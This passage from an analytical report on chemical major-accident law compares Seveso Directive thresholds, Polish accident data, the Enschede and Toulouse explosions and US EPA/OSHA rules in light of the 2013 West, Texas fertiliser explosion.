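Gajek and Michalik also simulate accidents in which the whole quantity of a substance escapes in a built-up area. A release of 10 tonnes of ammonia could kill 13 people and injure 75, while the same quantity of hydrochloric acid could kill 124 and injure 474. These are severe cases, since often only part of a stock escapes and not every plant has homes beside it. Lowering the thresholds would not be enough to address the acid hazard because, according to Gajek and Michalik, hydrochloric acid does not count toward Seveso status in any quantity.

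Labour inspectors visited more than 200 installations at non-Seveso plants and found negligence in accident planning at 82% of the plants. Most often, the plans were incomplete or out of date. At 70%, the employer had not provided enough people trained for rescue work, and at 35% had not told local residents what to do in an emergency. Inspectors did not make the same checks at Seveso sites, so the figures do not show how much of this poor preparation the directive would have prevented.

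### What the accident figures can show

Across the EU, member states had published 87 events for 2019 to 2022 in the European Commission's accident database, classing 62 as major accidents, 24 as near misses and one as "other". Most of the 87 occurred at upper-tier sites. The Commission treats the low numbers as evidence that the directive makes major accidents significantly less frequent, but it does not compare the plants covered with similar plants outside the directive.

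The accident figures are also uncertain. The Commission gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, which matches a count of all 87 events. Only 62 of those were classed as major accidents, which would average between 15 and 16 a year. Reports can take six months to two years to appear, and longer if there is an investigation or a court case. *Lower tier sites*, an October 2023 presentation by Wood, lists 24 selected accidents from 2022 and early 2023, and reports on 18 of them were still unpublished.

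Her presentation also shows that the lower tier's share of major accidents varies by industry. Since 2000, lower-tier sites have had 74% of the recorded major accidents in power supply and 42% of those at waste sites, but only 10% in general chemicals. Some of this variation must come from the mix of sites, because an industry with few upper-tier sites will have few upper-tier accidents.

Under the quantity criterion, member states must report any accident that involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, even if nobody is hurt. The threshold is 1 tonne for H1 poisons, 1.25 tonnes for chlorine and 2,500 tonnes for flammable liquids in ordinary conditions. Accidents at sites with larger stocks meet this criterion more easily, since 2,500 tonnes of flammable liquid is half the stock of a site that has just entered the lower tier but only a twentieth of the stock at the start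 of the upper tier.

Smaller releases are reportable if they do enough harm, such as one death, €2 million of damage on the site, or the hospitalisation of one person outside it for 24 hours. Governments should also report accidents and near misses with useful technical lessons.

None of these criteria applies to plants below the lower tier, because the directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers. If ten tonnes of ammonia escaped from a dairy outside the directive and killed several people, the accident would not meet the definition. The European figures therefore give some information about how accidents are divided between the tiers, but none about how often accidents happen at smaller plants.

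Polish law defines a major accident more broadly than the directive does, and includes accidents at any plant and in transport. Its criteria are also slightly looser. For example, an accident qualifies if it injures six people on the site and one of them spends 24 hours in hospital, whereas the European criterion requires all six to spend that long in hospital. According to Gajek, Poland recorded 29 major accidents or events with the features of one in 2022, 15 of them at plants. Four of the 15 were at upper-tier Seveso sites and 11 were at plants outside the directive's scope. (Her article gives the Seveso share as about 2%, but four out of 15 is 27%.)

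Whether a smaller plant is more likely to have an accident is a separate question. Gajek and Michalik divided the number of events by the number of plants or installations:

| Type of site | Average number, 2002–2007 | Events, 2003–2007 | Events per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier | 193 | 19 | 10 |
| Upper-tier (counted by installation) | 330 | 57 | 17 |
| Non-Seveso | 740 | 258 | 35 |

Gajek and Michalik conclude from these figures that non-Seveso plants are relatively more dangerous, with an accident rate about 2.5 times that of Seveso sites. Gajek puts the ratio at almost three for 2019.

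The comparison depends heavily on the denominators. The upper-tier rate is per installation, because one very large Polish site has dozens of installations. Counting installations instead of sites lowers the rate. Poland had 171 upper-tier sites at the end of 2010. If the number was similar in the earlier period, the rate would be about 33 per 100 sites, almost the same as for non-Seveso plants.

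The number of non-Seveso plants is unknown, so the denominator for their accident rate is even less certain. Of the 11 accidents at these plants in 2022, nine were at plants not on the environmental inspectorate's register. Dividing all 11 by the 760 registered plants gives a rate of 1.4 per 100, compared with 0.8 for Seveso sites, but this counts accidents at unregistered plants without counting the plants themselves. Counting only the two accidents at registered plants gives a rate of 0.3. Which group has the higher rate therefore depends on the method of counting, and one year with 15 accidents is too little data to draw firm conclusions.

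The Polish data are good evidence that serious accidents happen below the thresholds, but not that an individual plant there is more dangerous. They also count against relying on registers. The authorities had tried to list the plants outside the directive that were most likely to cause an accident, but most of that year's accidents happened at plants they had not listed.

### Lower thresholds with lighter duties

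Gajek (2025), in *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments*, looked for a rule to regulate some of these plants. She tried to base thresholds on accident simulations but abandoned the approach. In the earlier simulations, the number of casualties depended on the plant's location as well as the substance, which may explain the difficulty, since a national threshold has to be the same everywhere. Bello encountered a similar problem while working on the Seveso thresholds in the 1980s.

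She proposes instead to take either 2% or 5% of the existing Seveso quantities. At 5%, the H1 thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes would become 0.25 and 1 tonne. Applying both percentages to some other entries gives these thresholds:

| Substance | Seveso tiers (tonnes) | At 5% (tonnes) | At 2% (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 poisons | 5 / 20 | 0.25 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.4 |
| Chlorine | 10 / 25 | 0.5 / 1.25 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
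| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 / 200 | 2.5 / 10 | 1 / 4 |
| LPG | 50 / 200 | 2.5 / 10 | 1 / 4 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 / 25,000 | 125 / 1,250 | 50 / 500 |

The directive already uses both percentages. A plant with 5% of an upper-tier quantity holds just enough for a release that a Seveso site would have to report on quantity alone, which is a reasonable basis for the 5% version's higher threshold. The 2% version is harder to defend, because the directive lets the operator of a covered site leave an isolated stock out of the count if it is no more than 2% of the relevant threshold. It would be odd to regulate a workshop for holding 100 kilograms of an H1 substance when a lower-tier site could ignore the same amount in a remote store.

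A fixed percentage of the Seveso thresholds would be simple, and operators and inspectors could use the classifications they already know. But it would also carry over every compromise in the original thresholds. For instance, legislators raised the LPG quantities to avoid covering too many sites, so the scaled-down LPG thresholds would be high for the same reason. Hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide have no threshold to scale, so they would need their own entries.

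The duties Gajek proposes are lighter than those for Seveso sites. *Safety management in non-Seveso establishments in control of major accidents* (2012), from her institute, had already set out recommended procedures for plants below the thresholds. Gajek and Michalik describe the institute's proposals as an adaptation of the Seveso directive's prevention policy.

Even light duties would burden small firms. A dairy or an ice rink is unlikely to employ a process-safety specialist, so it would have to pay someone to work out its quantities and write the documents. A 2% threshold might also cover many ordinary businesses. A petrol station with 100,000 litres of petrol has about 75 tonnes, which is above the 2% threshold but below the 5% one. Wood considered it economically infeasible to apply the full directive to petrol stations, and regulators would still have to inspect or exempt them under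 a lighter regime.

Authorities would also have more work. If every plant on the fire service's list came into scope, Poland would have to supervise about three and a half times as many sites as it does now. Across the EU, authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year from 2019 to 2022, down from 69% in the previous period. The remaining sites were on other permitted schedules. If authorities had to make extra visits to small plants, they might inspect large ones less often.

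On balance, the case for a lighter tier is stronger for ammonia and chlorine than for fuel. A few tonnes of a toxic gas can kill people outside the site, and basic precautions, such as a current inventory, a workable emergency plan and trained staff, cost far less than a safety report. Many of the plants that labour inspectors visited lacked them. But some of those failings broke existing rules, and Gajek and Michalik call for proper implementation of current law. A new threshold would achieve little unless inspectors visited the plants to check compliance.

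### Other laws, batteries and hydrogen

A plant below the lower-tier threshold must still follow the EU's general workplace safety rules, which the directive leaves in force. These rules require employers to assess and reduce risks to their workers, whatever quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Because the rules mainly protect people at work, they do less for nearby residents and do not require an external emergency plan.

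National rules may apply to much smaller quantities. In Poland, storage tanks for many flammable liquids need technical inspection if they hold more than 1,000 litres, according to *Non-pressure and low-pressure vessels used for storing flammable liquids*, a guide from UDT, the country's technical inspection office. A thousand litres of petrol weighs less than a tonne, while the Seveso lower tier for petroleum products begins at 2,500 tonnes. Such rules help to keep each tank sound, but they do not cover the tanks' combined contents or how a fire at one would affect the others. Gajek considers the lack of specific duties on major-accident prevention the main gap.

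New technologies may widen the gap in coverage below the thresholds. In its 2025 report, the European Commission describes battery and hydrogen safety, especially in warehouses and storage, as "critical concerns". Hydrogen has its own entry in the directive, with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes and an upper-tier threshold of 50 tonnes, so a store with 4 tonnes and no other dangerous substances is below the lower tier.

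The Seveso Directive has no entry for batteries. But a burning lithium-ion battery can give off toxic and flammable gases, and the directive counts dangerous substances that could foreseeably form when an operator loses control of a process or store, if they would reach a qualifying quantity. Whether a battery warehouse is in scope may therefore depend on an estimate of how much gas a fire would produce. That is much harder to establish than the weight of chlorine in a tank, and two operators with identical stocks could reach different answers.

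Under the directive's preamble, the Commission should keep looking for gaps that new risks create and propose legislation where appropriate. For batteries and hydrogen, the 2025 report relies on authorities and experts sharing knowledge and good practice, including through webinars on hydrogen with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It proposes no new entry or threshold for either.

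## How the Enschede and Toulouse explosions changed the listed quantities

In 2003 the EU revised the listed quantities in Seveso II after two explosions, one at a fireworks depot in Enschede, the Netherlands, on 13 May 2000 and the other at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, on 21 September 2001. The directive applied in full to the Toulouse plant, but on paper it did not cover the Enschede depot.

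### The explosion at Enschede

The company SE Fireworks stored and repacked fireworks, mostly from China, in a residential district. *Explosion of a fireworks warehouse* (2009), by the French government's industrial accident bureau, BARPI, traces the disaster to a fire that started on a Saturday afternoon, when the depot was closed, in a workshop containing about 900 kilograms of fireworks. The fire spread to a storage cell through a hole drilled for water pipes, then to steel containers outside. One container exploded at 3:34 pm. About 40 seconds later a row of thin-walled concrete boxes began to explode, followed by the central store and the remaining containers. Experts estimated that the last blast was equivalent to 4 to 5 tonnes of TNT. Nobody has established what started the fire.

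No single container or box was licensed to hold more than 3.5 tonnes, but they stood less than a metre apart. Adding up a whole site's stock is meant to capture this kind of aggregate hazard.

*De vuurwerkramp* (2001), the final report of the official inquiry (Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp), counts 22 deaths, including four firefighters and three missing people presumed dead. The explosion injured about 950 people, destroyed more than 200 homes and left almost 300 others uninhabitable. BARPI instead gives 974 injured, and DutchNews.nl (2019) gives 23 dead.

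### What the depot held and how it was labelled

The fireworks carried labels from a United Nations system for transporting explosives, which sorts packaged goods into divisions by what happens if they ignite. BARPI compares what the depot was licensed to hold with the inquiry's estimate of what was there, after experts had reclassified the stock:

| Division | Main hazard | Licensed (tonnes) | Estimated (tonnes) |
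|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Almost the whole load explodes at once | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | Flying fragments | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 | Fire, with minor blast or fragments | 2 | 153.7 |
| 1.4 | Slight hazard if ignited in transport | 136 | 16.3 |

The licensed amounts here add up to 138 tonnes, but BARPI elsewhere gives a total of 159 tonnes, all in division 1.4. Wood and Duffield also give 159 tonnes in *Pyrotechnic and Explosive Substances in the Context of the Seveso II Directive*, their report on two seminars that European regulators held after the accident.

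Most of the stock was therefore more dangerous than its labels indicated. According to the Commissie onderzoek vuurwerkramp, Chinese fireworks usually arrived labelled 1.4, and experts did not know whether the producers had based this classification on proper tests. Fireworks in a more dangerous division also cost more to ship, which gave producers a reason to choose a milder one. Dutch authorities did not check the labels on imported professional fireworks, though Britain, Germany and the United States did.

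Even correct labels would have described the hazard of packages in transport, not of a full store. Wood and Duffield cite British research which found that division 1.4 goods could be much more dangerous than the transport tests indicated when stored in bulk or tightly confined. BARPI reports that fireworks at Enschede went from burning to exploding, although in theory they were no more hazardous than division 1.3. The inquiry also suspected that the small amount of division 1.1 material had made the rest more dangerous.

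BARPI records that after a fireworks explosion at Culemborg in 1991, Dutch authorities recommended separate classification procedures for storage instead of simply reusing transport results. They had made no progress on classification by the time of the Enschede explosion nine years later.

It is less clear how much mislabelling contributed to the disaster. According to Wood and Duffield's summary, the inquiry concluded that the disaster could not have happened if the depot had held only 1.4 fireworks. A later study for the Dutch parliament casts doubt on this. The researchers found that even consumer fireworks classified as less hazardous can explode all at once if a store catches fire, according to the University of Twente's *UT report 'Lessons from two fireworks disasters' presented*.

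### How 159 tonnes counted as 48

Seveso II counted only the explosive in a firework, not the packaging. Dutch authorities assumed that explosive made up 30% of the gross weight, so the depot's licensed 159 tonnes counted as about 48. This was about 2 tonnes below the lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes for fireworks, so the directive did not cover the depot. An assumption of 32% would have put it in the lower tier.

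The depot actually held about 177 tonnes, or 53 tonnes of explosive at the same 30%. This would have been enough for the lower tier, but only about a quarter of the 200-tonne upper-tier threshold. The inquiry considered the hazard severe enough for the upper tier.

The threshold was also a poor fit. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001), which accompanied the proposed amendment, points out that the directive sorted explosives by how easily they ignite. It put all fireworks in one category, whether they would burn mildly or explode together.

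### The 2003 rules for explosives

The European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003) replaced this scheme with the UN transport divisions. Division 1.4 kept thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, and all other divisions received 10 and 50 tonnes. The directive also changed how operators count articles such as fireworks. They count only the explosive an article contains if they know the amount, and otherwise must treat the whole article as explosive.

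Applying the old and new rules to the depot gives these results:

| Thresholds | Stock and labels | Share counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Licensed 159 tonnes, all labelled 1.4 | 30% | Outside the directive |
| 2003 | Licensed 159 tonnes, all labelled 1.4 | 30% | Outside the directive |
| 2003 | Estimated stock, correctly classified | 30% | Lower tier (upper-tier sum 0.99) |
| 2003 | Estimated stock, correctly classified | Whole weight | Upper tier (upper-tier sum 3.3) |

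The new thresholds would have made no difference if authorities had still trusted the labels and assumed 30%. Even with correct labels, the 30% assumption would have kept the depot just below the upper tier. The whole-weight rule therefore matters at least as much as the new divisions. It should stop authorities from using a flat national percentage, since an operator can hardly know what is in a particular firework from an average for all fireworks, but the directive does not define what counts as knowing the contents.

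Wood and Duffield report that experts at the seminars had recommended stricter thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes for mass-exploding goods, and wanted any 1.3 stock kept with 1.1 stock to count as 1.1. At 30% explosive content, the depot's 1.1 and 1.3 fireworks contained about 47 tonnes of explosive, more than twice the proposed upper-tier threshold. The European Commission dropped these stricter thresholds after public consultation, discussions with industry and a review of member states' impact assessments. Under the adopted rules, a tonne of explosive that can go off all at once counts the same as a tonne that mainly burns.

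Seveso III later dealt with another weakness of transport labels, which is that a 1.4 label applies to goods in a particular package. Operators who unpack or repack the goods must now use the stricter thresholds unless they can show that the goods still belong in 1.4. SE Fireworks repacked fireworks as part of its business.

### The unexamined warehouse at Toulouse

The Toulouse explosion, in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser plant, killed about 30 people and injured thousands. The warehouse held an estimated 300 to 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that did not meet the specifications for sale. Ammonium nitrate is used in both fertiliser and explosives. Good-quality fertiliser is hard to detonate, but contamination can make it much more sensitive.

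At the time, Seveso II had two entries for ammonium nitrate. One covered fertilisers, with thresholds of 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes, and the other covered more concentrated or technical material, with thresholds of 350 and 2,500 tonnes. Both were aimed at products in which ammonium nitrate supplied more than 28% nitrogen by weight, equivalent to 80% ammonium nitrate. Neither had a separate threshold for rejected material. Even under the stricter entry, the warehouse's contents would have been about equal to the lower-tier threshold of 350 tonnes.

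The plant still fell under the directive because it had large stocks of other dangerous substances, and the European Commission described the site as "fully covered". But the plant's safety study concentrated on other accidents, mainly releases of toxic gas, and had not examined an explosion in that warehouse. Tonnage does not determine which scenarios the operator studies, so a site can be fully regulated while one of its most dangerous installations goes unexamined.

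The cause is still disputed. French courts eventually accepted that a worker had tipped waste containing a chlorine compound used in swimming pools onto the nitrate shortly before the explosion. In 2017 a Paris appeal court convicted the operating company and the plant's former manager. The company rejected this account, and the explosion destroyed much of the evidence.

### Four entries for ammonium nitrate

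In December 2001 the Commission decided not to delay its proposal for the sake of Toulouse, partly because the plant was already covered. It left open a later change once investigators had reported. Governments then added new rules on ammonium nitrate during negotiations in the Council. The 2003 directive replaced the two entries with four, and Seveso III kept the same quantities. The last column shows how 300 tonnes of each material compares with the thresholds:

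| Material | Lower / upper tier (tonnes) | 300 tonnes as a fraction of each |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertilisers capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000 / 10,000 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 / 5,000 | 0.24 / 0.06 |
| Technical grade | 350 / 2,500 | 0.86 / 0.12 |
| Rejected material, and fertilisers that fail the detonation test | 10 / 50 | 30 / 6 |

Compound fertilisers contain ammonium nitrate mixed with phosphate or potash. The first entry covers those that can keep decomposing once part of the material has started to decompose, which operators check with a standard UN test. Most contain between 45% and 70% ammonium nitrate and must either have very little combustible material or pass a test of resistance to detonation. The entry also covers mixtures with 45% or less that can sustain decomposition, whatever their combustible content. The old entries had largely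 left out these weaker mixtures.

The fertiliser-grade entry generally covers fertilisers with more than 70% ammonium nitrate. The cutoff is 80% for mixtures with limestone or dolomite and 45% for mixtures with ammonium sulphate. A fertiliser qualifies for this entry only if it also meets the EU's requirements on resistance to detonation.

Technical-grade ammonium nitrate does not have to meet the fertiliser requirements, and its thresholds are lower. A product with 70% to 80% ammonium nitrate may contain up to 0.4% combustible substances, but above 80% the limit is 0.2%. Ammonium nitrate supplies oxygen to a fire or explosion and combustible impurities supply fuel, so a small change in composition can matter more than a large change in tonnage. The technical-grade entry also covers solutions of more than 80% ammonium nitrate in water.

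The fourth entry depends partly on a material's history. It covers material that a factory rejects during manufacture, and ammonium nitrate products that customers return for reworking, recycling or treatment because they no longer meet the specifications. If a customer returns spoiled fertiliser to the manufacturer, the fertiliser's lower-tier threshold falls from 1,250 tonnes to 10, even if its average composition has hardly changed. The contents and behaviour of such material are less certain than those of products that meet the specifications.

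Under the preamble to the 2003 directive, these low thresholds should not apply to end users who temporarily keep degraded or contaminated fertiliser before its removal. A farm could therefore hold 60 tonnes of it without being covered, while a reprocessing plant that received the same 60 tonnes would enter the upper tier. The material is no safer on the farm, but the exemption spares farmers from having to produce a safety report over a ruined delivery.

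Experts who reviewed the hazard after Toulouse had also suggested higher thresholds for bagged products. Wood says they thought these were less likely to become contaminated than loose material. The four entries don't distinguish between bagged and loose material, so a tonne of either counts the same.

### What a revised list can correct

The new ammonium nitrate entries would have covered a site that held only the contents of the Toulouse warehouse, which were at least six times the upper-tier threshold. They could not have changed the tier of the Toulouse plant itself, which already had the full set of duties. At most, a 10-tonne threshold would have made it harder for the operator and inspectors to treat 300 tonnes of rejected nitrate as unimportant.

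Listing a quantity also does not by itself keep a site away from housing. The European Commission noted that housing close to the sites had made both accidents worse. The Netherlands responded to Enschede by requiring a safety distance of 800 metres around stores of professional fireworks, which BARPI says forced more than half of them to close or move. This probably protected people living near those stores more than a change of tier would have.

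Smaller stores can also remain below the revised thresholds. NL Times' *Members of Parliament want ban on storage of fireworks in residential areas* reported that 405 sites in Dutch neighbourhoods stored up to 10,000 kilograms of consumer fireworks, the most a distributor could keep in one place without a permit. Ten tonnes of 1.4 fireworks is far below the 50-tonne lower-tier threshold. NL Times also reported that inspectors had found the wrong warning labels on 45% of the fireworks they tested. If the same ten tonnes belonged in a more dangerous division and their explosive content were unknown, the lower-tier threshold would be 10 tonnes, and the stock would just reach it.

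Changing the directive's thresholds takes legislation, and member states had until July 2005 to apply the amendment, five years after Enschede and almost four after Toulouse. National governments could act sooner, and by the time of the Enschede explosion, six member states, including France and Germany, already regulated fireworks sites well beyond what the directive required.

When the European Commission proposed the amendment, it argued that extending safety law step by step only after accidents was "contrary to the precautionary principle". It was defending wider coverage of mining, which it had also proposed after an accident, a cyanide spill in Romania. Wood warns that necessary technical changes may be ignored whenever reopening the directive is politically unviable. Enschede and Toulouse made reopening it easier, but the recommendation to stop relying on transport classes in storage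 dated from 1991.

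## American chemical rules and the 2013 explosion in West, Texas

American federal law, like the European Union's Seveso Directive, sets threshold quantities for dangerous substances, but it applies them to each "process" that holds a listed substance rather than to the total stocks of a site. It does this through two overlapping programmes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its Process Safety Management standard, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public through its Risk Management Program.

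In April 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people, killing 15. The EPA's programme covered the depot because it stored ammonia, but the material that exploded was ammonium nitrate, which was on neither agency's list. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that examines chemical accidents, published the official investigation as *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

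### How the two programmes count

OSHA's definition of a process includes any use, storage, manufacture, handling or movement of a listed chemical on a site, so even a tank used only for storage is a process. Connected vessels count as one process, as do separate vessels close enough together that one release could involve both. The EPA groups vessels on the same basis.

Both programmes have a threshold of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) for ammonia. Suppose a site has two tanks that each hold 4 tonnes of ammonia. If one accident could involve both tanks, they count as a single process with 8 tonnes, and both programmes apply. If the tanks are too far apart for that, they count as two processes, and neither reaches the threshold. The EPA's *Aggregating a substance located in multiple processes* confirms that operators do not add up a substance across separate processes. The Seveso Directive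 would count 8 tonnes in both cases.

The American method better reflects the reason for adding stocks together, which is that one accident may release them all, but it depends on the operator's judgement. The EPA expects operators to make a "reasonable determination" of whether an accident could involve two vessels, and be able to document it. An operator who wrongly treats two tanks as separate may never file a plan, so the EPA may have no reason to check.

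The EPA does not add different substances together when it applies its thresholds, even within one process. The EPA's *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels* gives the example of a vessel holding 6,000 pounds of butane connected to one holding 6,000 pounds of propane. The vessels are one process containing 12,000 pounds of flammable gas, but neither gas exceeds its own 10,000-pound threshold, so the programme doesn't apply. If the operator mixed the two gases, the possible fire would be about the same size, but the whole 12,000 pounds would count because the mixture is itself highly flammable.

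The table below compares the EPA's rule with the Seveso summation rule, which divides each stock by its threshold and adds the results. The example is a chemical works that keeps hydrogen and acetylene side by side as raw materials, and ammonia at the far end of the site.

| Stock | On site (tonnes) | EPA threshold (tonnes) | Covered by the EPA? | Fraction of Seveso lower-tier quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
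| Hydrogen | 4 | 4.5 | No | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Acetylene | 4 | 4.5 | No | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Ammonia | 6 | 4.5 | Yes | 6/50 = 0.12 |
| Sum | | | | 1.72 |

Under Seveso, the whole site is in the lower tier, almost entirely because of the hydrogen and acetylene. The EPA's programme covers only the ammonia. OSHA would cover the ammonia too. It would probably also cover the hydrogen and acetylene, because its 10,000-pound threshold applies to flammable gases as a class.

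The American threshold for ammonia is less than a tenth of the Seveso threshold. Many of the Polish dairies and meat plants that the directive leaves out might therefore have to file a plan if they were in the United States.

### Thresholds based on equal harm

Canada adopted the EPA's method for setting thresholds and described it in its *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*. The guiding principle is "equivalence of harm", which means a threshold quantity of one substance should be able to do about as much harm as a threshold quantity of another.

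For poisons, the EPA ranked each substance by an index:

index = IDLH / V

IDLH stands for "immediately dangerous to life and health". It is the highest concentration in air that a person could escape from within 30 minutes without irreversible harm or symptoms that would prevent escape. V measures how readily the substance gets into the air. It is 1 for gases, and for liquids it depends on molecular weight (MW) and boiling point in degrees Celsius (T):

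V = 1.6 × MW^0.67 / (T + 273)

A lower index means a more dangerous substance. Suppose a gas and a liquid both have an IDLH of 0.02 in the units of the index. The gas has an index of 0.02, which gives a threshold of 1,000 pounds. If the liquid has a molecular weight of 100 and boils at 100°C, its V is about 0.09 and its index about 0.2, so its threshold is 5,000 pounds. The EPA adjusted some of the thresholds it calculated this way for factors such as reactivity and how industry handles the substance.

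The thresholds for poisons range from 500 pounds, roughly the contents of a drum, to 20,000 pounds. This range is too narrow for the threshold quantities to be equally harmful. A substance with an index of 0.01 has a threshold of 1,000 pounds. One with an index of 10, which is 1,000 times higher, has a threshold of 20,000 pounds, but equal harm would require a million. The EPA's thresholds are therefore much stricter for the milder poisons than the principle requires.

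All listed flammable substances have the same threshold of 10,000 pounds. Past accidents suggested that smaller clouds of vapour were unlikely to explode, and the EPA calculated that an explosion of that size could kill people 100 metres away. For high explosives, it set the threshold at 5,000 pounds, the quantity that would produce a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, enough to damage buildings seriously and throw people to the ground. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the quantity, so eight times as much explosive only doubles that distance.

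Some people suggested that thresholds should also reflect local factors such as population density, safety equipment and the way a site uses the substance. The EPA agreed that these factors affect risk but decided not to include them. Chlorine and ammonia have too many uses for regulators to consider each one, and a substance is still hazardous when someone uses it in an unusual way. When the EPA modelled how toxic gas spreads, the quantities it calculated for moderate and extreme weather differed by a factor of about 100. The agency said its thresholds do not mark a "safe" level and that no such level can be determined.

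Location does affect an operator's duties once the EPA's programme applies. The programme has three levels, which, unlike the Seveso tiers, do not depend on tonnage. Level 1 has the lightest duties. It covers processes whose worst-case release would not significantly affect the public and which have had no accident with specified effects outside the site in the past five years. Level 3 covers other processes if OSHA's standard applies to them or they belong to one of ten industries, such as oil refining. Level 2 covers the rest. Operators must assess possible releases, including a worst case, and send the EPA a risk management plan, which they must update at least every five years.

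### The depot at West

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser and other supplies to farmers. On the day of the explosion, it had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in a wooden building and another 100 tons in a railcar. (An American ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 0.9 tonnes.) It also had 17 tons of ammonia in two pressurised tanks nearby.

The company kept the nitrate in plywood bins, and the building had no sprinklers. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that burning material, including soot and molten asphalt from the roof, probably contaminated the hot nitrate and made it able to explode. About 30 tons detonated at 7:51 pm, some 20 minutes after the first reports of the fire. When the Board reported in January 2016, law enforcement had not determined what started the fire. That May, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that the fire was a criminal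 act.

The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 injured people. Two of the dead were in an apartment complex about 140 metres away. A nursing home with 145 beds stood 150 to 190 metres away, depending on how one measures, and many of the seriously injured lived there. The blast damaged an intermediate school about 170 metres away so badly that the town demolished it. The explosion happened in the evening, after lessons had ended.

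The EPA's cube-root rule gives a rough estimate of how far such a blast reaches. If ammonium nitrate is half as powerful as TNT, 30 tons of it would produce a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch at about 180 metres, a little beyond the school. The depot was surrounded by open fields when it opened in 1962, but the town gradually grew towards it.

Several federal rules applied to the depot's chemicals, or might have:

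| Rule | Ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's Process Safety Management standard | Above the threshold, but exempt as retail | Not listed |
| EPA's Risk Management Program | Covered, Level 2 | Not listed |
| Federal emergency-planning law | Local response plan | Inventory report only |
| OSHA's explosives standard | Not relevant | Storage rules, rarely enforced |

The depot held more than three times OSHA's threshold quantity of ammonia. But OSHA exempted retailers, and had come to define a retailer as any business that made more than half its income from direct sales to end users. Farmers counted as end users, so the depot was exempt. The exemption probably also affected the depot's duties to the EPA, because the depot would have been in Level 3 if OSHA's standard had covered the ammonia.

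OSHA had included other chemicals in its standard because of their reactivity rating of 3 or 4. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3, and the Board concluded that OSHA had left it out inadvertently. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but dropped the idea, citing limited resources and other priorities.

When the EPA drew up its list in the early 1990s, it considered including reactive substances such as ammonium nitrate. It left them out because it decided it had no adequate technical basis for estimating their effects beyond a site. It listed high explosives in 1994, but their manufacturers challenged the listing in court. The EPA removed the explosives in 1998 after the manufacturers promised measures to improve local emergency response.

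A total of the depot's hazardous stocks would have left out the ammonium nitrate, because it can include only listed substances and the EPA had not listed ammonium nitrate. If the EPA had listed it even at 20,000 pounds, the agency's highest threshold for a toxic substance, the stock in the building would have been at least four times the threshold.

The Seveso Directive does list ammonium nitrate, but it might not have covered the depot either. If the material met the EU's requirements for fertiliser grade, all 160 tons would have been 12% of the lower-tier quantity of 1,250 tonnes. Adding the ammonia's fraction would have brought the sum to about 0.4, below the 1 at which the directive applies. If the material had failed the detonation test, the depot would have been in the upper tier, which would then have started at 50 tonnes.

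### What the risk plan considered

The company's 2011 plan dealt only with ammonia. It listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion. The explosion damaged the ammonia tanks, and the Chemical Safety Board warned that a stronger blast could have released their contents over the town. OSHA's standard would have required the company to study where its hazards were relative to one another. The Board thinks this would probably have drawn attention to how close the nitrate was to the tanks.

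The Board also found that the depot's employees and local responders were more aware of the hazards of ammonia than the hazards of ammonium nitrate. The company had operating procedures, training and step-by-step emergency instructions for an ammonia release. This is fairly good evidence that listing a substance makes a difference, because both substances were at the same site under the same management. But a company that left fire out of its ammonia plan might also have written a poor plan for ammonium nitrate.

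The company listed the ammonium nitrate in its 2012 inventory report under the emergency planning law, although Texas had decided that an exemption for agricultural use applied to the depot. But the law did not require a local response plan for that substance, and the volunteer fire department had held no drills at the depot. The Board concluded that the department was probably unaware that the nitrate could explode.

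### A duty with no minimum quantity

The Clean Air Act's general duty clause applies whatever the quantity, unlike the general duty in the present Seveso Directive. Owners and operators of sites with listed or other "extremely hazardous" substances must identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences if a release happens. Under § 68.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the EPA's list and thresholds do not limit this duty. The butane and propane in the EPA's example therefore fall under the clause but not the risk programme.

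The clause probably applied to the ammonium nitrate at West. In a 1989 report, a Senate committee favoured presuming that a substance is extremely hazardous if it can do serious harm through "blast, fire, corrosion or other reaction". The EPA says it has not excluded reactive substances from enforcement, and it can act before or after an accident.

A legal argument against applying it is that the Act defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission into the air, which people have generally taken to mean gases and liquids, not a solid such as ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board replies that a blast wave is also an emission, and notes that the EPA used blast waves to set its threshold for high explosives.

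The Board believes the EPA could probably have cited the company under the general duty clause, but the EPA did not cite it for unsafe storage of ammonium nitrate, even after 15 people had died. The EPA does not claim that the clause is as easy to apply as a specific regulation. With a specific rule, a regulator can check whether a plan exists and is up to date. The clause does not itself require operators to submit a plan, so small sites can easily go unnoticed. The regulator must first find the site, then show that the substance is extremely hazardous and that the precautions were inadequate.

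The clause gives the EPA legal authority below the thresholds, but in practice it is a weak substitute for listing a substance. At West, it did not lead the company to protect the nitrate from fire. One depot is too little evidence to judge the clause everywhere, and it may work better in industries with clear standards that inspectors can cite.

### The Board's recommendations and the rules in 2026

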